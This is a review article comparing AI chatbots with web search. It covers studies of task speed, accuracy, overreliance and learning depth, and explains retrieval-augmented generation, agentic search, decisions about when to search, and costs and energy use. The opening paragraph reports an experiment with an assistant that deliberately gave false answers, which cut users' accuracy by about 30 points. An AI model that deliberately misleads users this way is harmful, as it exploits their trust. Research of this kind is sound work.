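*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* reports a similar trade-off in a 2026 experiment where people looked for information in videos. A helpful AI assistant raised accuracy by up to 35 percentage points and cut the time taken by up to 25%. An assistant that gave deliberately false answers lowered accuracy by 29.1 points for short videos and 32.5 points for long ones, mostly because people skipped the video and relied on the assistant.

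### The pattern, and how old the models are

The table brings together the six experiments that compared a chatbot with a search engine. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Experiment | Chatbot | Time | Accuracy | Ratings | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 95 people | GPT-3.5, no web search | 11.35 minutes, against 18.75 with Google | Equal overall, better on a look-up, worse on a fact-check | Chatbot higher | 71% approved a false date |
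| Spatharioti and colleagues, 90 people | GPT-3.5, no web search | 1.6 minutes, against 3.4 with Bing links | Equal on four choices, 47% against 93% on the fifth | Chatbot higher | 53% chose the wrong car on the fifth |
| Liang and colleagues, 24 tasks | Bing Chat, with web search | Less with the chatbot | Equal | Chatbot higher | – |
| Kaiser and colleagues, 1,526 people | ChatGPT, early 2025 or before | Less with the chatbot | Better with the chatbot | Google preferred | – |
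| Simmich and colleagues, 97 people | Free Copilot, with web search | – | 68.2%, against 65.9% with Google | Google higher | Mistakes not marked |
| Bean and colleagues, 1,298 people | GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ | – | No better on what to do, worse on naming the condition | GPT-4o users readier than the control group to recommend LLMs | 61% of the conditions named were wrong |

All six experiments used models that developers have since replaced with stronger ones. The most dated results are those that depend on a particular mistake. A current chatbot would probably give the right cargo space for the 4Runner and correct the date of the Copenhagen conference. Yazan and colleagues had planned to take their questions from a public collection that earlier chatbots with web search had answered badly, but newer models got most of these right, so the researchers had to write five of their six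 questions themselves.

The time savings should last longer, because they come from reading one answer instead of several pages, though a chatbot that runs many searches before replying will save less time. Overreliance has also continued beyond the models of 2023, since people still accepted wrong answers from GPT-4.1. If newer chatbots make fewer mistakes, accepting their answers does less harm on average. But accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as before, and the participants were poor at telling which answers were wrong.

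The medical result is the hardest to extend to newer models. Bean and colleagues expect these models to do better on medical tests but say it is unclear whether users will benefit. A better model could learn some of the symptoms people leave out by asking about them, as a doctor does. It would also have to make the right suggestion stand out from the wrong ones, because users often missed it. The 2024 models already named a fitting condition about twice as often as their users wrote one down.

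## Do people learn less from a written answer than from a list of links?

The experiments in which people finished sooner with a chatbot measured whether they completed a task, not what they knew afterwards. That hardly matters to someone who needs one measurement to choose a car. But someone taking up gardening may learn the subject by reading several pages, so skipping that reading could reduce how much they learn. The largest study of this question supports that concern, but two well-designed smaller ones found no difference between the tools, and a third found a gap that could be due to chance.

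### Seven experiments on giving advice

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants for *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). In most of the experiments, they randomly assigned people to learn about a practical topic, such as planting a vegetable garden, from either an LLM or ordinary Google links. People could usually take as long as they liked, and then wrote advice on the topic to a friend.

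*Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) reports that LLM users consistently felt they had learned less and put less effort into their advice, which was shorter, less factual and more generic. In one experiment, 1,501 independent readers who didn't know which tool the writer had used rated the LLM users' advice as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to the press release in Price (2025), *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article*.

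Google users may simply have come across more varied facts. To test this, the researchers limited 1,979 people to a single query and showed everyone the same facts, either as linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) also describes an experiment on healthy living in which everyone used Google, but some learned from its links and others from an AI Overview. People who had read a summary still gave poorer advice.

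Another experiment, with about 800 participants, tested a version of ChatGPT that supplied web links with its answers. Only about one in four clicked on any of the links, and the ChatGPT users still developed shallower knowledge than people who used Google, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*.

These accounts give the direction of the differences but not their size, which could be small because large samples can detect small differences. If the first experiment's 1,104 participants were split evenly between the tools, it had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.17 standard deviations. With a gap that small, a randomly chosen Google user would do better than a randomly chosen ChatGPT user only about 55% of the time.

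### Does joining the sources yourself build knowledge?

Melumad and Yun think the work of searching produces the deeper knowledge. "Traditional search forces you to pose queries, compare sources and synthesize," Yun told New Mexico State University. An LLM does most of the synthesis for the user.

The experiment with identical facts shows that the gap doesn't depend on Google users finding better information, and the one with AI Overviews shows that it doesn't depend on using a different company's product. The clicks show that offering sources is not enough to make people read them. LLM users also spent less time learning, as the theory predicts.

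People who read a summary did less combining of information themselves and also spent less time on the subject, so the experiments can't easily separate the effects of the two. A more direct test would make some summary readers combine information, for example by asking them to reconcile two summaries that disagree. Melumad plans to study tools that add "healthy frictions" of this kind.

The advice is also an indirect measure of knowledge. Someone who has just read a list of gardening tips may write less than they know because they see little reason to expand on the list for a friend. Hedrih points out that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, which gave them little incentive to make the effort. However, the researchers got the same result with topics that mattered personally to participants.

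In an earlier study, *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) asked 91 university students to research nanoparticles in sunscreen and justify a recommendation, using either Google or an older model, ChatGPT-3.5. They similarly concluded that LLMs reduce both mental effort and the depth of students' research.

### A study of debated topics that found no difference

Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, tried to measure learning more directly. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. They expected chatbot users to do worse.

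The researchers gave each of 194 people one of four statements to look into: that bottled water should be banned, that social media is good for society, that more people should become vegetarian, or that students should wear school uniforms. Half used a search interface built for the study, and half used a chatbot running on OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. Before and after using the tool, participants listed arguments for and against the statement and explained their own view in a few sentences.

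| | Search interface | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments listed afterwards | 2.58 | 2.77 |
| Critical reasoning (0 to 4) | 2.85 | 2.82 |
| Time with the tool | 5.5 minutes | 8.0 minutes |

Neither learning measure differed significantly between the two tools (p = 0.55 for new arguments and 0.77 for reasoning). People also felt they had learned almost the same amount with both.

The researchers had calculated that they needed 202 participants for a 90% chance of detecting a moderate difference, about half a standard deviation. They fell eight short, which barely changed that chance. The bigger limitation is that a study of this size would detect a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations only about one time in five. Judging by the published standard errors, chatbot users might have listed anywhere from 0.4 fewer to 0.8 more new arguments on average. A large loss of learning therefore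 seems unlikely, at least on these topics, but the study could have missed a small one.

Yu and colleagues also changed one of their measures after seeing the data. They had planned to subtract the number of arguments each person listed before the task from the number listed afterwards. Most people did not repeat their earlier arguments, so the difference meant little, and the researchers counted new arguments instead. The change was reasonable and they disclosed it, but the new count also credits people with learning arguments they already knew but did not think of until the second attempt.

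GPT-5 mini, the same model that ran the chatbot, did most of the marking. The researchers checked 20 random responses by hand for each measure and found high or perfect agreement.

### Eight days of learning about nutrition

Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting?*, followed people for longer. They asked 80 people to learn about nutrition and meal planning for at least ten minutes a day over eight days, randomly assigning half to use ChatGPT and half to use Google. Google users added "-ai" to every search to remove the AI Overview. Everyone then took a 13-question test of how well they could remember, apply and evaluate facts.

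The ChatGPT group scored an average of 11.62 and the Google group 12.86. Mittal and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT users learned less, especially in "higher-order critical learning", but the evidence is weak. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069), and that p-value matches a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.14.

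Only 14 of the 40 people assigned to ChatGPT and 21 of the 40 assigned to Google finished. Some found the daily diary too demanding, and the researchers removed others for poor entries. Random assignment made the two groups comparable at the start, but more than half of the participants left, so those who finished in one group may differ in motivation or ability from those who finished in the other.

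The claim about higher-order learning rests on two of the nine multiple-choice questions. On the one about interpreting a nutrition label, the ChatGPT group went from 64% correct before the study to 57% afterwards, while the Google group went from 62% to 95%. On the other, about animal and plant protein, 21% of the ChatGPT group and 57% of the Google group were right. Neither result would pass the stricter threshold that researchers normally use when they run nine tests at once.

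The diaries are more informative than the scores because they show how each group learned. Google users described judging a source's credibility in 31% of their entries, and ChatGPT users in none. Google users reported browsing without a specific question in 44% of entries, compared with 9% for ChatGPT users. ChatGPT users more often came away with something ready to use, such as a meal plan or a grocery list (47% of entries, compared with 6% for Google users). One ChatGPT user asked how much of each nutrient a balanced meal needs and received a meal plan instead. Someone deciding what to eat might prefer the plan, but it doesn't teach them how to design one themselves.

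This fits Melumad and Yun's view that a chatbot takes over the choosing and comparing. Mittal and colleagues don't claim that these habits caused the lower scores.

### Learning which political claims are true

Political knowledge is easier to test because researchers can ask people whether they believe specific claims. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran randomised trials for the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. In the main trial, 1,147 British residents rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of the four topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again. The chatbots were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a model from the French company Mistral,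 none of which searched the web as newer chatbots do.

Researching statements with a chatbot or a search engine made people more likely to believe true ones and less likely to believe false ones. The effect was almost the same with either tool, but chatbot users finished in 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 for search engine users.

The researchers describe the two tools as equally effective, but their results don't rule out a modest advantage for either. On their statistical scale, research improved people's beliefs by 0.26, and the chatbot added 0.02 to that, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. They had decided in advance that a difference within 0.05 of zero would be negligible, and the range extends beyond that on both sides.

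In a separate trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to support whatever the user already believed, or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither version changed people's beliefs more than ordinary GPT-4o did.

### Why the results disagree

Sample size may explain part of the disagreement. If written answers reduce learning slightly, Melumad and Yun's experiments were large enough to detect the effect and Yu and colleagues' study was not. Sample size can't explain all of it, because the political trial was also large. The studies also asked people to do different things with what they had learned.

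| Study | Time with the chatbot | What people did afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melumad and Yun | Less than with search | Wrote advice to a friend | Better with search |
| Yu and colleagues | 46% more | Listed arguments and explained a view | No detectable difference |
| Mittal and colleagues | At least 10 minutes a day with either tool | Took a knowledge test | Higher with search, but not significantly |
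| Luettgau and colleagues | About 10% less | Rated true and false claims | No detectable difference |

How learning is measured probably matters most. A person can recognise a false claim after reading one good summary, but to write useful advice they have to remember details, choose among them and be willing to write them down. Advice to a friend also has no set length, so a person who makes less effort writes less. Yu and colleagues asked directly for arguments on both sides, which may have prompted more writing from people who would otherwise have stopped early.

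Effort could also affect how much people learn. In Yu and colleagues' study, chatbot users spent longer with their tool than search users did, while in Melumad and Yun's, LLM users spent less time. If people learn by working with the material, the extra time may have made up for the chatbot combining the information for them. Yu and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the chatbot's long replies simply took longer to read.

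The topics differed as well. Most adults have heard arguments about school uniforms, so they had little to learn from either tool, a limitation that Yu and colleagues acknowledge, whereas fewer people know when to plant out tomatoes. According to the press release on Melumad and Yun's paper, LLMs may be less useful than web search for learning how to do something, which would fit the different results for gardening and political facts. Melumad sees no problem with using an LLM for a quick factual answer.

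Pay explains less of the disagreement, because Yu and colleagues also paid participants a fixed amount (£3.39). But fixed pay does make the results harder to apply to people with a stake in learning. Someone about to spend money on seeds may ask a chatbot more questions, or open the links that most participants ignored.

### What people remember weeks later

None of these four studies tested people again after a delay. Akgun and Toker (2025), in *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps*, did. They randomly assigned 123 information systems students to use ChatGPT, Google, an electronic textbook or no tool while working through three tasks on data privacy law. The students took a quiz without any tools after each task, and another test three weeks after the last one. These are the average scores out of 100 for the first task, which was about knowing and understanding the law:

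| | Straight after the task | Three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 82.6 | 65.5 |
| Google | 79.1 | 67.8 |
| Electronic textbook | 66.0 | 67.6 |
| No tool | 60.2 | 59.3 |

ChatGPT users lost 17 points and Google users 11, while the textbook group lost nothing, which erased ChatGPT's early lead over the textbook. The gap between ChatGPT and Google was small both times and, with 38 and 29 students, could easily be due to chance. On the second task, applying the law, these two groups scored within two points of each other both times. On the hardest task, evaluating a real privacy notice, the students with no tool had the highest average, but the differences were not significant.

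Every student also attended a 50-minute class before each task, so the tools supplemented teaching. A person learning alone from a chatbot has no such class. The study does show that the timing of the test matters, since a test on the same day would have put ChatGPT well ahead of the textbook.

The evidence of poor retention is stronger when students use AI to do their exercises. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares maths students' results before and after ChatGPT's release. It reports that students did worse on word problems, which AI can easily solve, in supervised tests without AI, while their results in unsupervised work appeared to improve. However, the study has no search engine group, and a student who hands over a problem skips the practice, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about gardening still has to read the answer.

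## How is web search joined to a language model?

Some people in the learning experiments read an AI Overview, and others read ChatGPT answers with web links. Both products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model writes from documents that software has fetched. Early RAG systems searched once for every question. Newer ones may search twenty times or not at all, so developers have to work out when a search is worthwhile.

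### One long question, step by step

The long description from the person with weak muscles and purple eyelids also mentions a new face cream and a sister with lupus. If they want to know what could be wrong and which tests to request, word matching alone would favour pages about lupus and face cream.

A language model first rewrites the user's description as several short queries, such as "proximal muscle weakness purple eyelids", "face cream eyelid discolouration" and "blood tests muscle inflammation", adding medical terms that the user doesn't know. Google calls this step query fan-out and runs the queries at the same time. Research in the survey by Mo and colleagues found that queries rewritten by hand don't always find the best pages, so some developers train the rewriting model on the quality of the results its queries return. Some systems also ask the user a clarifying question before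 searching.

The system then looks up each short query in an index, often matching by both words and meaning. It usually retrieves passages, since only a few paragraphs of a long medical article bear on the question.

This produces several ranked lists whose scores have no common scale, because BM25 adds up word weights and the other method measures closeness of meaning. A standard solution is to ignore the scores and use only each result's position. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009) proposed this in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*. Their formula adds up one fraction for every list:

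score = Σ 1 / (60 + position in the list)

A page scores 1/61 for first place in a list, 1/62 for second place, and so on. In this invented example, a page scores 0 for a list it does not appear in.

| Page about | Word matching | Matching by meaning | Score | Score without the 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatomyositis | 3rd | 2nd | 1/63 + 1/62 = 0.0320 | 0.83 |
| Lupus | 2nd | 8th | 1/62 + 1/68 = 0.0308 | 0.63 |
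| Face cream allergies | 1st | Missing | 1/61 = 0.0164 | 1.00 |

The dermatomyositis page comes first because both lists ranked it high, although neither put it at the top. Without the 60, the face cream page would come first on the strength of one list, so the constant limits the damage that a single bad ranking can do. When Cormack and colleagues merged 30 rankings, any constant from 30 to 100 gave almost the same results. Across their experiments, merging beat the best single ranking by 4% to 5% on average and lost only once, to a ranking that a person had helped to produce. The gain is small but consistent, although it comes from combining search methods with each other and not with a language model.

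These first rankings are rough because the engine has to produce them from an enormous index in a fraction of a second. In a step called reranking, a slower model then reads the question together with each of the top-ranked passages and reorders them. This model can use the whole description, so it can move down a lupus page that matches only the sister's illness.

The software next pastes the top passages into the model's input with the question. Including more text makes it more likely that the input contains the answer, but it costs more and can add text from bad pages. OpenAI lets developers choose a low, medium or high amount for its web search tool and caps the total at 128,000 tokens, even for models that accept more.

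The model writes its answer word by word, as it would without search, but the retrieved passages make some words much more likely. It can still use what it learned in training. Mo and colleagues list conflicts between that knowledge and the passages as an unsolved problem.

Finally, the system adds links to the answer. OpenAI's tool records which part of the answer each link belongs to. It can also return a list of every URL the model consulted. This list is often longer than the list of citations, so a page can influence an answer without being cited.

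### The original formula

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method and its name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They joined BART, a language model with 400 million parameters, to a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 that they had cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. The main formula is

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y is a possible answer and z is a passage, and the sum runs over the few passages that match best. The retriever gives each passage a weight, p(z | x), which is larger when the passage's numbers are closer to the question's. p(y | x, z) is the probability that the model writes the answer y when its input contains the question and that passage. The formula averages these probabilities over the passages, giving the best matches the most weight.

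This version, which Lewis and colleagues call RAG-Sequence, uses one passage at a time for the entire answer. A second version, RAG-Token, does the averaging separately for each token:

p(y | x) ≈ Π Σ p(z | x) × p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

Π means multiplying the results for all the tokens, and yᵢ is the token the model is about to write. The difference between RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token matters when an answer needs facts from two passages. Suppose an answer has two words and the system has two passages of equal weight. The first passage gives the first word a probability of 0.9 and the second word 0.1, and the second passage does the reverse. RAG-Sequence gives the whole answer a probability of 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.09. RAG-Token gives each word a probability of 0.5, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

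Lewis and colleagues trained the language model together with the part of the retriever that encodes questions, using pairs of questions and answers without labeling which passage was the right one. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, their RAG-Sequence model got 44.5% right. T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters and no retrieval, got 34.5%, and a system that copied answers out of retrieved passages got 41.5%. RAG also got 11.8% right on questions where no retrieved passage contained the answer, on which a copying system would score 0%.

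In one example, the model used both retrieved passages and what it had learned in training to write a one-sentence clue about Ernest Hemingway. One passage had most of the weight at the start of the title *The Sun Also Rises*, and another did at the start of *A Farewell to Arms*. After the first word of each title, the weights evened out, because BART could finish the titles from its training.

Current systems usually skip the averaging and put all the chosen passages into one input. The model can then weigh the passages and compare them directly, but there is no explicit record of how much each one affected the answer.

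### Using a language model for part of the ranking

Reranking with an LLM takes a lot of computation because the model has to read every candidate page. Porat and Yom-Tov (2026), in *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries*, had the model read only some of them. Their system, the LLM Active Approximation Model (LAAM), starts with a BM25 ranking. An LLM, DeepSeek V3, scores 15 of the pages for relevance, and a much smaller program learns to predict those scores from the wording and meaning of the query and page. The system then finds the page where the program's prediction differs most from the BM25 score, has DeepSeek score that page, retrains the program and repeats. Finally, it ranks the pages by the program's predictions.

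Porat and Yom-Tov tested LAAM on 50 topics from a 2004 research collection. Each topic comes as a short title, a medium-length description and a long narrative. The table gives the average share of the top ten results that were relevant.

| Version of the query | BM25 | LAAM, about 100 pages scored by the LLM | LLM scores every page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 0.353 | 0.305 | 0.108 |
| Description | 0.205 | 0.169 | 0.128 |
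| Narrative | 0.243 | 0.459 | 0.526 |

On the narratives, LAAM reached 87% of the precision of full LLM reranking using 3.3% of the energy (430 kilojoules per query against 12,900). Most of the improvement was at the top of the list. LAAM scored 0.257 on mean average precision, which reflects the position of every relevant page, and full reranking scored 0.449.

The abstract describes the gains on shorter queries as lower, but the table shows losses. Both LAAM and full reranking did worse than plain BM25 on titles and descriptions. Full reranking did so badly on titles that the set-up may be partly responsible, since earlier research that Porat and Yom-Tov cite found LLMs competitive with the best trained rankers. The narratives also spell out what makes a page relevant, in effect giving the LLM the criteria for scoring its results, and the patient with purple eyelids would not know enough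 to write them.

The energy saving also depends on what LAAM is compared with. Going by the published figures, DeepSeek uses about 4.3 kilojoules per page, and full reranking covers about 3,000 pages. The 3.3% is therefore 100 pages out of 3,000. Having the LLM rerank only BM25's first 100 pages would use about as much energy as LAAM, so it would be fairer to compare how many relevant pages each of those two finds.

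The result still supports having the search engine choose its ranking method by query length. On these topics, BM25 was the best choice for short queries and the worst for long ones, and measuring a query's length takes very little computation.

### From one search to many

In the process described so far, the system writes its queries before reading any results. In agentic search, the model reads the results of one search and then decides whether to run another and what to look for. For the patient, a first search might turn up the term "heliotrope rash". A second search for that term leads to dermatomyositis, and a third finds the tests that confirm it. OpenAI's tool lets its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, search, open pages and find text within a page. A non-reasoning model passes on the user's query and answers from the top results, which OpenAI recommends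 for quick lookups.

*Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) is the largest record of how agents search. It covers 14.44 million search requests that outside programs sent to DeepResearchGym, a free search service for researchers, between June and December 2025, and groups them by time and topic into 3.97 million sessions.

About 48% of the agents' sessions had a single query, compared with 78% in older studies of human searchers. Among the agents' sessions with more than one query, 90% had ten or fewer. About 89% of the gaps between the agents' requests were shorter than a minute, but people need time to read, so these gaps are not directly comparable with those between human searches.

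Ning and colleagues used a small language model, GPT-5 nano, to label what each session was for and how each query differed from the one before. Of the labelled sessions, 89% looked for facts, 7% needed reasoning or comparison, and 4% asked how to do something. The agents' next moves differed between these groups:

| Change from one query to the next | Fact-seeking sessions | Reasoning sessions |
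|---|---|---|
| Near-repeat of the same query | 34% | 18% |
| Another side of the same topic | 36% | 48% |
| Narrower query | 21% | 26% |
| Broader query | 9% | 8% |

Near-repeat queries rose to 43% of moves by the ninth step of fact-seeking sessions. The documents they returned overlapped by 78% on average, so a long run of them probably wastes effort. The agents rarely broadened a query, and when they did, they often narrowed it again at once. In one session, an agent searched for Napoleon's campaigns, narrowed the search to Italy in 1796, broadened it again, and then narrowed it to the Egyptian expedition.

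The researchers also checked whether the agents learned new search terms from what they had found. On average, 54% of the words an agent added to a query had appeared in results earlier in the session. The figure was 78% for narrower queries and 21% for near-repeats. This fits the "heliotrope rash" example, but a word can appear in both places by coincidence, especially when the results run to thousands of words.

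The logs contain no answers, so they can't show whether extra searching helped. They come from only 558 internet addresses and probably include many searches by researchers testing their own agents. Searches triggered by ChatGPT users may be quite different.

The agents varied the number of documents they asked for in only 1.35% of sessions, so most adapted only their wording. Adapting the wording may be enough for good results. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026), an agent that searched only with BM25, which matches words, had the highest accuracy in the paper's comparison when GPT-5.5 wrote the queries. A competing system that matched by meaning made 73.8 tool calls per question without doing better. Word matching is weak when a query lacks the right terms, but a capable model can supply them.

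Each search makes the next one more expensive because it adds to the model's input. If every search adds 8,000 tokens and the model processes its whole input after each one, 15 searches require it to process 960,000 tokens, although the pages total only 120,000. Developers charge much less for text that a model has already processed, but the cost is still considerable. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a test of finding papers that could inspire new research, agents that carried a growing input through 14 to 20 tool calls cost about eight times as much as one that made few searches and judged each paper separately. When Claude Fable 5.1 ran the agents, every one cost more than a dollar per query. The software around the model also affects the cost. With the same model and search method, the Pi-Serini agent made 15.2 tool calls per question, compared with 23.2 for an earlier agent, and a full test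 run cost $95 instead of $400.

### Deciding whether to search

The simplest rule is to search every time, which one of OpenAI's older interfaces for developers still does. Another fixed rule is to search when a question contains words such as "today" or "price". Such rules are predictable and need little computation, but a word list misses questions about facts that have changed, such as a tax threshold, when the wording gives no sign of the change. Google similarly decides for each query whether to show an AI Overview.

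In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) tried to predict what a model would know. They wrote 14,000 questions about people, places and works, such as who directed a film, and used Wikipedia page views to measure each subject's popularity. They compared GPT-3 with and without the best-matching Wikipedia paragraph.

| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
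| Right without retrieval | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong without retrieval | 17% | 49% |

Retrieval corrected 17% of the answers and turned 10% from right to wrong, for a net gain of 7 points. The retrieved paragraph contained the answer for 88% of the questions it corrected, but for only 14% of those it made wrong. GPT-3 could usually answer questions about popular subjects without retrieval, so a bad paragraph could only make those answers worse.

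Mallen and colleagues therefore retrieved only when the subject's popularity was below a threshold, which they set separately for each kind of question. Their best version reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points better than any method that treated all questions alike. It had the further advantage that GPT-3 wrote its own background paragraph before answering questions above the threshold. With BM25, GPT-3 used retrieval for only 40% of the questions.

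The popularity threshold is now mainly of historical interest. Mallen and colleagues expected larger models to learn little more about obscure subjects, but leading models now answer most questions on tests of such facts without search. Popularity is also a poor guide to whether a model knows recent facts. A head of government's page gets many views, but the model may not know that they resigned this morning. Popularity can't be used for the patient's question either, because it names no subject to look up.

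A classifier, a small model that sorts questions into groups, can handle a wider range of questions. Developers can train one on past questions, each labelled with the simplest method that answered it correctly. The classifier then sends easy questions straight to the language model, gives harder ones a single search and reserves repeated searching for the hardest. Adaptive-RAG, which appears in the review *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques* (2026), adjusts retrieval to the complexity of the question in this way. However, a question can look simple and still be hard for a particular model. "When did this museum open?" is easy to understand, but the answer may not have been in the model's training data.

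Developers can instead train the language model to decide whether to search. *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2024) describes an early approach in which the model learned to write special markers that indicate whether retrieval would help and how good its draft is. OpenAI's current tool also lets the model decide, based on the user's message. This works only as well as the model can judge its own knowledge. A model that guesses as readily as GPT-5 did on SimpleQA Verified might skip many searches it needs.

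### Weighing accuracy against cost

A search is worth running when

(accuracy with search − accuracy without) × value of a right answer > cost of the search

OpenAI charges 1 cent per web search plus its usual rate for the retrieved text, which is $2 per million tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol, according to its price list, *Flagship models*. *A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search* (2026) reports that a search adds about 8,000 tokens. Reading them costs 1.6 cents, which brings the cost of the search to 2.6 cents. A 500-token answer without search costs about half a cent, so an answer with one search costs about 3.1 cents. That is at the lower end of the 3 to 10 cents that the same paper gives for a query with OpenAI's search.

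The accuracy figures in this table are invented.

| Question | Without search | With search | Search pays if a right answer is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous, stable fact | 99% | 98% | No amount |
| Common health question | 95% | 97% | More than $1.30 |
| Obscure fact | 30% | 85% | More than 5 cents |

In the first row, search does harm even if it is free. In the second, someone who is curious might not pay $1.30 for two extra points of accuracy, but someone about to take a medicine would. The value of an answer depends on the user's situation, and a classifier given only the question has to estimate it. The formula also treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer. *DeepStress* (2026), a test of search agents, points out that avoiding a wrong answer may be enough for a user, in which case a model that declines to answer can save the cost of a long search.

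The next table uses the results of Mallen and colleagues to show how much a good rule for deciding when to search can help. It applies the 2026 prices to 100 of their questions. The third row assumes a rule that searches for 40 questions, including 14 of the 17 where search corrects a wrong answer and 3 of the 10 where it makes a correct answer wrong.

| Rule | Searches | Right answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
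| Never search | 0 | 34 | $0.50 |
| Always search | 100 | 41 | $3.10 |
| Imperfect rule | 40 | 45 | $1.54 |
| Perfect rule | 17 | 51 | $0.94 |

Always searching costs 37 cents for each additional right answer, and the imperfect rule costs about 9 cents. The rule also gets more questions right, because it avoids most of the searches that would turn a right answer into a wrong one. With a current model and a better search engine, both the 17 and the 10 would change, and so would the advantage of a rule.

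### Time and energy per query

Conventional search engines typically return results in 10 to 100 milliseconds, while a language model takes 1 to 10 seconds or more, according to earlier research that Porat and Yom-Tov cite. Agentic search takes longer. The median fact-seeking session in the DeepResearchGym logs lasted 40 seconds, and deep research, the most thorough kind of agentic search, can take tens of minutes, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research*.

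Comparisons of energy use often start from an estimate that a ChatGPT request takes 2.9 watt-hours (Wh), about ten times the 0.3 Wh usually given for a Google search. Porat and Yom-Tov (2026) still repeat both figures. The ChatGPT figure goes back to *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (de Vries, 2023), which used a research firm's estimate that ChatGPT needed 3,617 servers with a combined demand of 564 megawatt-hours a day. That works out to about 6.5 kilowatts per server around the clock and, at 2.9 Wh each, roughly 195 million requests a day.

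Newer estimates of the energy a chatbot request uses are about a tenth as large. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* puts a typical GPT-4o request at around 0.3 Wh. Epoch AI attributes the difference to more efficient models and chips, and to the older estimate's assumption that requests involved far more text than they do. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, list similar figures from companies: 0.34 Wh for the average ChatGPT query, from OpenAI's chief executive, 0.24 Wh for Google's median Gemini text prompt, and a median of 0.31 Wh from Microsoft researchers. The claim that a chatbot request uses ten times as much energy as a search is therefore out of date for ordinary requests, and the search figure is also an old estimate.

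These numbers describe a typical request, and an AI search may not be typical. Retrieved pages add to the energy used because the model has to process them. Garland and Heneghan simulated a university's energy use for AI requests, with RAG as one of six kinds. In the simulation, the most energy-intensive 10% of requests used about 60% of the energy. Multiplying a typical figure by the number of messages would underestimate the university's use by a factor of about 3.4, partly because one message can set off several calls to the model. Companies publish too little data to check these results.

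| Task | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional search | 10 to 100 milliseconds | About 0.3 Wh (old estimate) |
| Ordinary chatbot request | 1 to 10 seconds | 0.24 to 0.34 Wh |
| LAAM, about 100 pages scored by the LLM | – | About 120 Wh |
| LLM reranking of about 3,000 pages | – | About 3,600 Wh |
| Deep research | Up to tens of minutes | – |

LAAM uses less energy than full reranking, but Porat and Yom-Tov estimate that it still uses about as much per query as 400 ordinary chatbot requests. They could not measure DeepSeek's consumption directly, so they estimated it from public data about the service. The absolute numbers are therefore less certain than the ratio between them.

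Agentic search could also raise energy use per query back to around the older estimate. An agent that calls its model 15 times at 0.3 Wh a call would use 4.5 Wh, more than de Vries's 2023 estimate for a single request. The real amount could be higher, because the input grows with each call, or lower, because the system can reuse some of its earlier processing.

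## When does web search improve a language model's answers?

Web search greatly improves a language model's answers about recent and obscure facts. It adds little when the model already knows the answer, and it can make the answer worse when the retrieved pages are poor or the question has no answer. Researchers found this by giving a model the same questions with and without web search. Most of these experiments didn't test people using a list of links, so they don't show whether AI search beats a search engine.

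### Recent facts

The gain is largest for events after a model's training cutoff. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) measured it with 200 questions about news from November and December 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the questions from groups of articles about the same event, so answering one usually required facts from several pages. A person checked every question. Each model answered once without internet access and once through a simple agent that could run up to five searches and open up to five pages.

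| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10% | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 60.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10% | 27% |

The models scored above zero without search because some answers are easy to guess. For example, several models correctly guessed the CIA when asked which US agency had carried out a strike on a dock in Venezuela.

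The gain also depends on the software that runs the searches. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their own agent with the companies' search tools, GPT-5.2 rose from 74% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 82% to 40%. The companies publish too little about these tools for others to explain the difference. Some models also gained less than they could have because they did not always use the agent correctly. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, requested searches in the wrong format on 44% of the questions.

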